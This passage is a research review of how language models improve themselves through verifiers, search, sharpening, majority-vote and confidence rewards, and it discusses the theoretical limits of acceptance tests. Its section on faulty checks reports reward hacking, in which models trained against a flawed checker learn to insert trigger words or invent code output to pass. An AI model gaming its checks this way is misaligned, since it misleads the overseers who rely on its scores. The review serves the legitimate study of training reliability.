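*RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for partial progress. After each attempt, the agent estimates what share of the task it completed, and receives a bonus if this exceeds its best average success rate so far. If that rate is 0.4 and the agent estimates 0.6, the bonus is 0.2. An agent can therefore receive a bonus for finding the right item in a shop even if it fails to buy it. RetroAgent also stores written lessons and retrieves them for similar tasks.

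It beat GRPO by 15.4% on WebShop, the simulated shop where Reflexion's notes had not helped, and by 27.1% on Sokoban. It combines external and internal feedback, since the environment determines whether the task succeeded but the agent judges its own progress.

### Searching with a strong check

A reliable check can also guide a search without training. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves programs without changing the language models that write them. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes it, a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. The system picks earlier programs from a database, and language models propose changes to them. The evaluator scores the new versions, and the system adds the best correct ones to the database. It also preserves some variety in features such as length, so that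 the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve often evolved programs that search for a mathematical object, rather than the object itself. The evaluator ran each program for a fixed time and scored the best object it found. Other uses of AlphaEvolve listed in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) include data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication and more efficient training of language models.

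Designing the evaluator takes human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They gave the system much of their knowledge of the problem through the evaluator.

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, combines search with training. It writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, started from a network trained on code, mathematical text and human proofs. A separate model translated about a million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one, and learned from every attempt that Lean verified. Even a bad translation was useful for training, because it was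 still a precise statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove.

For very hard problems, AlphaProof generates many variants of the problem and trains on them before returning to the original. On two sets of competition problems, this raised the share solved by 15 percentage points over a long search alone. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a system for geometry, together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. AlphaProof needed days of computation, far more time than the human contestants had.

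Lean played a similar role in research in 2026. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and had written the result fully in Lean. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on related questions, held back one result because its Lean verification had not finished.

In August, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had been asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Claude failed but found a partial result. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the result and how it related to earlier work. Claude also worked with another employee to write a version of the result in Lean, which passed the checks of a standard validation tool.

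People made the request, examined the result and helped write it in Lean, so this was not unaided improvement. Lean checked the proof step by step, which is stricter than a model's review in ordinary language, such as Aletheia's. People still have to confirm that a formal statement means what they intended, because Lean checks only the proof of the statement it receives.

### When the check is faulty

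Most checks are weaker than Lean. If the tests for the median function in the first section used only lists of odd length, the faulty draft would earn the full reward, and training would make the model more likely to produce it. This kind of reward hacking requires no intention to cheat, because training reinforces any answer that passes the tests.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted faults in a checker to see what two small models would learn. The models had to add and subtract decimals, so the researchers always knew the true accuracy.

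| Fault in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower progress to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower progress to a similar level |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

With "Certainly", the models started with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly, but with "python" they wrote code and made up its output. One answer gave about −33.05 for a sum that comes to 79.637. When the checker accepted close answers, it soon accepted nearly every wrong answer too. Almost every group of answers was then marked entirely correct, which left GRPO with no training signal.

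The checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome, because the models learned to produce the kind of answer that triggered the error. In one comparison, a checker with fewer errors caused a collapse, while one with more errors caused only a plateau. The faults were artificial and the task was simple, but the results show why a small, consistent loophole can do more damage than frequent random mistakes.

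A fault can also stay hidden. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Lin (2026) trained models that read both images and text, using scores from Gemini, which Lin calls a verifier but which is a judge in the terms used here. The model wrote four answers to each question, and training favoured the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. On MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, one model gained 9.6 points on the questions used for training and 8.0 on new ones.

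On MMMU, a test of college subjects, the same method raised accuracy on the training questions by an average of 3.52 points across six combinations of model and judge. Accuracy on new questions fell by 1.42 points, so testing only on the training questions would have made the method appear to work.

The judge was only part of the problem, because most of what the models learned did not carry over to new questions even when Lin ranked the answers by their true correctness. The gain was then 6.67 points on the training questions but 0.80 on new ones. Keeping only pairs in which the judge was highly confident in the preferred answer turned the average loss into a gain of 0.98 points. The test had 200 new questions, so these averages amount to two or three answers per model.

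### Collapse under a real check

Training can fail even when a program runs and tests the answers. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on competitive programming problems with a reward of 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise. The model's pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200.

That was a single run, but shorter runs showed the same pattern. Lin chained ten rounds of 20 steps and tried five random seeds at each of two model sizes. Accuracy typically peaked within a round and then dropped, and the 7-billion-weight model finished at 11.8% on average. Penalties for drifting from a reference model did not prevent the drop.

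Lin's explanation for the fall in accuracy is that training first strengthened useful behaviour, then narrowed the model's answers around brittle patterns and weakened its general programming ability. Exploiting the tests can't easily explain the fall, because the measured reward fell too.

The training algorithm mattered too. Most runs used REINFORCE, an older method, without adjusting rewards for the group's average. GRPO raised the final average to 20.7%, but accuracy still fell about 17 points from its peak by the end of each round. With REINFORCE, saving the best version and stopping the next round soon after the point where the previous one had peaked gave 22.2%, though with only three seeds.

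DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and kept its gains, so training with verifiable rewards does not always collapse. But a correct reward is not enough to make training stable, so developers have to monitor accuracy and save earlier versions of the model.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers also disagree about whether successful training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably.

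GRPO can reinforce only answers that the model has already produced, so the model must have some ability from the start. This supports the argument that training makes existing abilities more reliable. Lin describes the early gains in the programming runs as a sharpening of behaviour already learned in pretraining. Guo and colleagues likewise say that the pretrained model has substantial potential for reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation can bring it out.

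A loss of variety in the answers would also fit this view. Lin cites a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues in which repeated training, with methods other than RLVR, raised pass@1 but made the answers less diverse. Such a model does better with one attempt at each problem but might solve fewer problems when given a hundred attempts at each.

One way to test this is to give the original model many more attempts. If it then solves everything the trained model can, training has only made correct answers that the original model could already produce more common. The pass@4 gains in the ThinkTwice experiment don't show whether this happened, because four attempts are far too few.

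AlphaProof appears to have gained new skill from training. Its final version solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 steps of search per problem, a level earlier versions could not reach even with vastly more search. GPT-J went from getting almost no two-digit sums right to 89.5% accuracy on longer ones. This also looks like a new skill, although the model had answer hints during training and may at first have been struggling with the unfamiliar format.

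Training can build on its own results, which weakens the argument based on how the algorithm works. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts. It would need about 6,900 attempts to have an even chance of solving it, so a GRPO group of 16 attempts would almost never contain a success. Practice on easier problems might raise the success rate to 1%, and then about 15% of groups would contain one. Each step reinforces something the model has already produced, but the trained model may end up far beyond what the original could find in practice.

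Part of the disagreement is therefore about how many attempts to allow. A language model gives almost any answer a tiny probability, so with unlimited sampling hardly any ability would count as new. If the number of attempts is realistically limited, AlphaProof's result is good evidence that long training against a strong check can extend what a system can do. But AlphaProof is a specialised prover with a built-in search, and the result may not hold for an ordinary language model trained on final answers.

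## If no new information comes in, where does improvement come from?

A proof checker or an answer key gives a model new information during training. A model that trains only on its own outputs and judgements of them gets none, yet its accuracy can still rise. The usual explanation is that the model already has knowledge that it often fails to use. Several researchers have tried to work out how much a model can improve this way and when the improvement has to stop.

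### The data-processing inequality

The puzzle comes from a basic result in information theory. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose Y depends on X, and someone computes Z from Y without looking at X again. The data-processing inequality then states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

For example, if a photograph is so blurred that it contains no trace of a number plate, no amount of editing will recover the number.

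Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to self-training. Let X be whatever determines which answers are right, and let Z_t be the model's weights after round *t*. The model generates training data from Z_t, and the next weights come only from that data, so

I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t).

Random sampling doesn't help, because random numbers contain no information about the task. If an external signal S, such as a test result, also affects the training, the limit becomes

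I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t).

The extra term is the information the signal provides about the task beyond what the weights already contain. It raises only the upper limit, so the model may still fail to learn the new information during training.

If the judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, its feedback is internal in the sense used here, although Li and colleagues count a frozen judge as an external signal because it doesn't change along with the model. The copy can restore information that the model has lost in later rounds, but it can't add information that the starting weights didn't contain.

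They also predict that performance will fall in a loop with no external signal, because each round loses information through sampling and training errors. Their example is a judge that had to infer the criteria for a good answer and then trained on its own verdicts. It accepted fewer answers each round, although the answers stayed the same. Model collapse, covered in a later section, is another example.

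However, the inequality limits information, not accuracy. A majority vote over a model's answers can be right far more often than a single answer, so training the model to give the majority answer can raise its accuracy. This adds no information, because anyone could have computed the vote from the original model's samples. The model may even lose information about the less common answers.

### Knowledge that takes work to reach

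*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) points out that classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. For such an observer, the number 8,633 already contains its prime factors, 89 and 97, but a person has to work them out and learns something useful by doing so.

Finzi and colleagues' main example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at board games without learning from human games. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so by the classical measures the trained network contains almost no information beyond them. Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, epiplexity, for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Computation can increase epiplexity, although the structure may not be useful for any particular task.

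AlphaZero shows that computation can produce skill, but it had a perfect check, since the rules determine who has won each game. A language model that judges its own essays has no comparable check.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, apply a similar idea to language models. They start from the observation that models are often better at judging answers than at producing them. Self-improvement can then reduce the computation needed to reach good answers without adding any knowledge.

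They call the model's score for an answer its self-reward. This can be any internal feedback that takes the form of a score. Sharpening is any process that moves the model towards the answers with the highest self-reward. Most of their theory uses the simplest version, the logarithm of the probability that the original model π assigns to the whole answer:

r_self(y | x) = log π(y | x),

where *x* is the question and *y* the answer.

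The model can easily compute this score for a given answer by multiplying the probabilities of the successive pieces of text. Finding the answer with the highest score is much harder, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces there are about 10^470 possible answers that are 100 pieces long.

Choosing the most likely piece at every step, which is called greedy decoding, can miss the most likely answer. Suppose an answer starts with A with probability 0.6 and with B with probability 0.4. After A, three continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has probability 0.2. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9, so that complete answer has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding misses this answer because it starts with A.

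Huang, Block and colleagues prove that finding the most likely answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so a method that was fast for every model and question would also give fast solutions to a large class of problems for which none are known. Particular cases may still be easy.

Training can do the search in advance. One method samples many answers to each question, keeps the one with the highest self-reward and fine-tunes the model on it. Once the most likely answer has a probability above one half, greedy decoding always finds it, so training doesn't have to make the model certain.

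The other method is reinforcement learning with the self-reward and a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the original model. The ideal result is

π_new(y | x) ∝ π(y | x)^(1 + 1/β).

Suppose the original model gives one answer a probability of 40% and another 20%, a ratio of 2 to 1. If β is 1/3, the exponent is 4 and the ratio becomes 16 to 1. The formula does not depend on whether an answer is correct, so a common wrong answer gains probability in the same way as a common right one. The next section covers a related convergence theorem for majority-vote rewards.

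### The coverage condition

A model can learn from its likeliest answer only if that answer turns up among the samples. Huang, Block and colleagues measure how hard this is with a coverage coefficient:

C_cov = E[1 / π(y*(x) | x)],

where y*(x) is the likeliest answer to question *x* and the average is over questions. If the likeliest answer always has a probability of 5%, the coefficient is 20, which is also the average number of samples needed to see it once. A few hard questions can dominate the average. If the probability is 50% for half the questions and 0.1% for the rest, the coefficient is 501.

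They prove that, for any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities, the number of samples must in the worst case grow at least in proportion to this coefficient. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can do better if the model has a suitable mathematical structure.

Good coverage makes sharpening possible, but the theory depends on the assumption that a model's most likely answers are good. To test this, the researchers sampled up to 50 answers per question from seven models, including GPT-3.5 and several small open models from 2024, and chose the most likely answer. This method beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task, but beat greedy decoding for only some.

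Drawing more samples sometimes made the result worse. Short answers tend to have higher probabilities, so selecting by probability could favour answers that skipped the reasoning, as happened with GPT-3.5 on school mathematics.

Fine-tuning on the selected answers also improved accuracy. Compared with greedy decoding from the original model, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% on MATH but only 2% on GSM8K. These figures are on the high side because the researchers trained only on combinations that had looked promising and reported the best version from each run.

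### The generation-verification gap

Whether a model can improve by filtering its own answers depends on how well it can tell good ones from bad. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers from model *f*, and let f[w(û_g)] be the same answers after reweighting by the scores of a verifier model *g*. The gap is

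gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

In self-improvement, *f* and *g* are the same model. The simplest reweighting keeps the answers that score above a threshold and discards the others.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question and 40 are right. When it checks them, it accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 40 | 60 | 40% |
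| Accepted answers | 32 | 18 | 64% |

The gap is 24 percentage points. Dividing it by the largest possible gain, here 60 points, gives a relative gap of 0.4. Song and colleagues calculate the relative gap for each question and take the average.

Filtering can improve accuracy more easily than the revision described earlier, where a strong model has to fix many errors for each right answer it breaks. A filter raises average accuracy whenever it accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, whatever the starting accuracy. At the rates in the example, it would raise accuracy from 95% to 98.1%.

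*Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that a strong model's mistakes tend to be harder to spot, and that checking helps models of weak to medium strength most. If the model with 95% accuracy accepted 70% of its wrong answers, filtering would raise its accuracy only to 95.6%.

A gap shows only that the filtered answers are better than the full set. For the model to improve, its answers have to vary enough for a filter to be useful, and training has to bring its answers up to the quality of the filtered set. Measuring the gap separately also avoids the common error of attributing the whole gain in accuracy to filtering. In one experiment, after one round of training, two models' accuracy rose by more than the gap because they had also learned the required answer format.

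### Where the gap appears

Song and colleagues tested base models, which have had no training after pretraining, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones. For each mathematics question, each model wrote 128 answers and checked each answer once.

The smallest models mostly had no gap on mathematics. Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, for example, solved some problems, but filtering their answers brought no improvement with nearly every kind of check. The result depends on the check, however. Another table in the paper shows a gap of 3.4 points for Qwen-2 0.5B when it only had to label answers as correct or incorrect.

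When models reasoned about each answer and then scored it from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew with pretraining compute. The absolute gap did not, partly because better models have less room to improve. Combining different checks sometimes widened the gap. Qwen-2 1.5B had gaps of 5.3 and 2.8 points with two checks used separately, and 7.7 points when an answer had to pass both.

The task mattered as much as the model. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Qwen-2 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights answered 14% to 41% correctly, but checking their own answers always improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that checking can't supply a fact the model never learned.

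On small Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited, even though checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles and had a gap of 17 points, while the smaller Qwen-2 models had gaps close to zero. The smaller models apparently could not do even the simple reasoning needed to check a grid.

Two later papers complicate the finding that larger models gain more. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models gained little from checking their own answers, and that stronger models were worse at checking their own answers but better at checking those from other model families. Models often favoured solutions that resembled their own reasoning, and training them to reason could strengthen this bias. Song and colleagues mainly tested base models, which lack this training, and that may explain part of the disagreement.

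*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to solve problems did not make it better at checking its own answers, but training it to check them did make it better at solving problems. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has also become better at checking its answers.

### Why repeated rounds stop helping

Song and colleagues also repeated the process, training Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights on their own filtered answers. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four model sizes.

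The answers also became less varied. The chance that at least one of a few samples was right went up, but the chance that at least one of many was right went down. The researchers suggest that, for some questions, the models rejected rare correct answers and settled on common wrong ones. Filtering has little effect once nearly all the answers to a question are the same.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this slowdown with two equations:

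dU_s/dt = −αE and dU_v/dt = −βE.

U_s is the model's uncertainty about an ordinary answer, and U_v is its uncertainty about the best answer it can select from several samples. Lower values are better. E is a driving force that grows with the gap between them, G = U_s − U_v. If α is larger than β, the gap shrinks, so the force weakens and progress slows exponentially.

In the simplest version, the gap closes completely and the solver's uncertainty falls by a total of αG₀/(α − β), where G₀ is the starting gap. If the selected answers never improve, β is zero and the uncertainty falls by G₀. If they improve half as fast as the ordinary ones, it falls by twice as much.

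The curves fitted Phi-4-mini's uncertainty well over ten rounds of training. The model's accuracy on the training questions rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K. Sun and colleagues also compared three versions of a model with one billion weights. The version already trained with reinforcement learning improved most slowly, which suggests that heavily trained models may have less left to gain.

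But the researchers assumed these equations because they resemble the data, and a good fit doesn't show what causes the slowdown. The measure of verification is also indirect, because the best of several drafts improves when a model writes better drafts, even if the model's judgement stays the same. And uncertainty can fall while a model becomes more confident in its mistakes.

The researchers also added some answers from the stronger DeepSeek-V3 early in training, late in training or evenly throughout. The timing changed final accuracy by at most 2.2 points. Compared with self-improvement alone, the extra answers changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +3.4 points on average, so outside data doesn't always help.

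### The gap for facts

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of gap. A computational gap exists when a solution is easier to check than to find, as in Sudoku. An aesthetic gap exists when a model can recognise good writing that it can't produce. A factual gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it.

One study taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it, and with enough training the gap usually closed. When the models then trained on unrelated facts, recall fell sharply but recognition lasted better.

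The researchers also replaced some facts with new versions. The models then gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and new answers when checking them. Such a model would be poor at filtering out its own outdated answers.

Newer commercial models had similar gaps. GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When asked to check scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. If it judged its own guesses equally well, keeping only the ones it accepted would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. But the incorrect scores came from the researchers, and a model may be more likely to accept its own mistakes. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether this filtering improved the model's answers.

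That difference could explain why Song and colleagues found almost no gap for facts. A model may recognise the right answer when someone else suggests it, but it can't select an answer it never produces. The gap also depends on how often a fact appears in the training data. It is small for facts that are very common or very rare there, and largest for those in between.

### What an acceptance test cannot guarantee

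All these methods need some way to decide which changes to keep. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that when an AI system proposes changes to itself, no automatic test can make this decision perfectly for every possible program. A perfect test would always finish, accept every improvement, and reject every other change.

The proof constructs a program that defeats any given test:

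1. Take an existing program that performs badly.
2. Write a replacement that contains a copy of the test and can refer to its own code. A standard theorem in computer science guarantees that such programs exist.
3. The replacement runs the test on itself.
4. If the test accepts the replacement, it performs badly. If the test rejects it, it performs well.

The test is therefore wrong either way. A similar argument applies to a system that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals. Letting the test make random choices doesn't help if it must still be right at least two-thirds of the time in every case. Keeping the test secret makes the harmful program harder to write, but the program still exists.

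The theorem makes the strong assumptions that programs can run for any length of time, that their true quality can depend on everything they eventually do, and that the guarantee must cover every program, including ones designed to defeat the test. It does not apply to tests that consult a person.

A test can avoid every bad change by rejecting everything, or catch every good one by accepting everything. Accepting only changes that come with a formal proof of improvement is more useful, but such a test will always miss some real improvements.

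Both guarantees become possible if the test limits how long each program can run, how many proposals it considers and how long each proposal takes to generate. The test can then try every proposal. The proof no longer applies, because a program that runs the whole test inside itself exceeds the time limit.

However, these guarantees cover only what a program does within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which each one makes the program faster at one task and breaks another. With ten tasks, the results are as follows:

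| Updates accepted | Tasks solved within the limit | Tasks solved with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The test accepts each update because it meets the test's standard, but the program solves fewer and fewer tasks overall. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) derives a statistical limit for tests that sort safe changes from unsafe ones by their measured features. If safe and unsafe changes look similar, a test that almost never accepts an unsafe change must also reject most safe ones. In one calculation, where the two groups' average scores differ by one standard deviation, a test that accepts only one in a million unsafe changes accepts about 87 in a million safe ones. The limit does not apply to a test that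 proves a change safe, although such proofs may be available only for small changes.

### What people infer from these theorems

Moser and colleagues prove only that a perfect guarantee for all cases is impossible, and they say explicitly that this doesn't rule out self-improvement. A system can improve on average with a test that makes some mistakes, as the worked example of filtering shows.

Some conclusions drawn from the data-processing inequality are also broader than it supports. The subtitle of *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) states that self-improvement and the "Singularity" are not near unless models can build and test explicit theories or programs. The paper's central argument is narrower. There is no reason for a model to improve if it only learns to reproduce its own outputs, so it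 needs some other standard for choosing between changes.

Sharpening selects among the model's outputs rather than just reproducing them. Whether this improves the model depends on how well the self-reward matches real quality, which the inequality doesn't address. Zenil and colleagues note that the share of outside information in each round can shrink towards zero while the total correction it provides still grows without limit. Their argument is therefore compatible with long stretches of training with little outside feedback.

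A system with a fixed limit on what it can do may still have a lot of room to improve in practice. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, distinguishes finding acceptable solutions more often from being able to reach new ones. In an experiment with simple logic programs and no neural network, one search tried candidates in a fixed order, and another used each failed test to skip candidates that would fail in the same way. Both could reach the same 2,187 target programs, but the fixed-order search needed 1,094 checks on average, and the other needed about 10.

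## Can a model be trained on its own confidence or majority vote?

In theory, a model can sharpen its answers without outside information, whether those answers are right or wrong. Label-free reinforcement learning does this by using the model's own confidence or a majority vote as the reward. In several experiments, accuracy rose almost as fast as it did when the reward was based on true answers. But long training on many questions made accuracy fall again, and some weak models got worse from the start.

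### Rewards from votes and confidence

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the questions of a benchmark without using the answers. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning. The model writes 64 answers to each question, and a program finds the most frequent final answer, â. The reward for answer *i*, whose final answer is a_i, is

r_i = 1 if a_i = â, and 0 otherwise.

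GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the answers, just as it would with true labels. The program takes a new vote each time a question comes up, so the target can change as the model improves.

Intuitor, another method from 2025, rewards self-certainty instead. Before writing each piece of text, a model assigns a probability to every piece in its vocabulary. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from all being equal, averaged over the answer:

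r(x, y) = (1/|y|) Σ_t D_KL(U ‖ π(· | x, y_<t)).

Here |y| is the number of pieces in answer *y* to question *x*, U gives every piece in the vocabulary the same probability, and π(· | x, y_<t) is the model's distribution for the next piece. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. With a vocabulary of two pieces, D_KL is 0 if the model is split 50–50, 0.51 if it is split 90–10 and 1.61 if it is split 99–1.

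Entropy rewards are similar. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty, so the simplest version gives a higher reward for lower average entropy:

r(x, y) = −(1/|y|) Σ_t H(π(· | x, y_<t)).

Another version of the confidence reward uses the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. Unlike a majority vote, confidence rewards also work for text without a final answer, such as an essay.

### Early gains

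Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each benchmark. The table shows the accuracy of single answers before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

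The gains were large in mathematics and small or negative on GPQA's science questions. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was nearly as accurate after training with TTRL as it was after reinforcement learning on the same questions with the true answers.

The trained model also did better than the votes it had started from. On MATH-500, the majority vote among 64 answers from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 66.4% of the time, while single answers from the trained model were right 83.4% of the time. The model could not have passed its first votes if training had only taught it to repeat them, so the votes must have improved during training.

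Part of the gain probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 32.5% on the second-hardest, so difficulty was probably not the main obstacle. Its answers to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy on that level rose to 71.2%. The model may mostly have learned to stop writing and state its answer clearly. On the hardest level, accuracy rose less, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

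Intuitor also did nearly as well as training with true answers in mathematics. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems. Its average on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 66.5% with Intuitor and to 67.1% with true answers. On two programming benchmarks, which the model had not been trained for, it scored 38.5% with Intuitor and 31.5% with true answers.

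However, a model with 3 billion weights lost general knowledge when trained with Intuitor. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, fell from 36.9% to 24.5%, while training on true answers raised it slightly. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that voting worked better than self-certainty. Qwen3-8B's average on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 47.6% to 58.2% with TTRL but only to 52.1% with Intuitor.

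### Contaminated tests and random rewards

These gains could have other explanations. A model may have seen the test questions and answers during pretraining, so training might only help it recall them more reliably. Or it may improve almost regardless of which answers are rewarded. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites 2025 studies that raise both concerns, including one in which Qwen models improved with rewards unrelated to correctness. A Qwen model's gain on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that voting provides a useful signal.

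On MATH-500, TTRL also raised the scores of models outside the Qwen family, by 15.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 10.2 for Mistral-Nemo. These gains are much smaller than the 36.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but they can't be explained by a peculiarity of Qwen.

Newer questions are a better check for contamination. The Qwen2.5 models came out in 2024, so they can't have memorised answers to the 2025 AIME competition. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) ran TTRL on that competition in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 6.4% to 15.6%. AIME has only 30 questions, so this is a gain of about three questions.

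Wilson and colleagues looked for overlap between their 29,000 reinforcement learning problems and the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, which they used for testing. One problem appeared word for word and two more were very similar, but leaving out all three made no significant difference. The check did not cover pretraining data.

They also compared the direction in which different rewards would change a model's weights. The changes from random rewards had no consistent direction in common with those from true answers, but the changes from majority votes did. The vote therefore carries information about correctness that a random reward lacks. Researchers would have to train the same model with random rewards to find out how much of the accuracy gain depends on that information.

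### How a majority becomes a near certainty

He and colleagues derived what a majority-vote reward does to a single question. Training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the current model π. If each update went all the way to the optimum, the new model would be

π_new(y | x) = π(y | x) e^(r/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The reward is 1 for answers that match the vote and 0 for the rest. Training therefore multiplies the probability of every matching answer by e^(1/β) and that of every other answer by 1, before dividing all of them by Z.

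Let *p* be the total probability of the majority answer. After the update it is

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Dividing p′ by 1 − p′ removes Z, which leaves

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p).

Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If β is 1, that factor is about 2.72.

| Full updates | Odds of the majority answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 40% |
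| 1 | 1.81 | 64% |
| 2 | 4.93 | 83% |
| 3 | 13.4 | 93% |

As in the sharpening formula, the result is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong. Each step of real training moves only part of the way to the optimum, so training needs many more steps than the table suggests. He et al. prove that the probability of the majority answer still converges to 100% if, among other assumptions, that answer never changes and every step makes it more likely.

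In one experiment, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, was trained on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. After 100 passes over a problem, the model had usually become more confident in the answer it already preferred. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

The formula treats each question on its own, but training on one question also changes the model's answers to others. He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems where its most confident answer was usually wrong. Its answers to two other problems then went from wrong to right. These two were a favourable choice, because they were the two that had improved when the model trained on them directly. Even so, the result shows that a model can learn something useful from a question while becoming more certain of a wrong answer to it.

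### Rise and collapse

He and colleagues then trained the same model on about 17,000 problems, once with majority votes and once with true answers. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on true answers on three competition benchmarks. With more training on majority votes, the model's answers agreed with each other more, but its accuracy fell, a case of reward hacking.

Tuning delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The researchers varied four settings, including the batch size and the strength of the penalty for drift, across five rewards. Even when they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the data.

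The rewards failed in different ways.

| Reward | Main failure |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Gradual loss of accuracy |
| Self-certainty | Gradual loss of accuracy |
| Probability of the whole answer | Answers became too short |
| Entropy, in two versions | Answers filled up with repeated text |

The last two failures follow from the formulas. Short answers tend to have higher total probabilities, a bias that also affected the sharpening experiments in the previous section. Average entropy falls when a model adds text that is easy to predict, such as a phrase it has just repeated several times.

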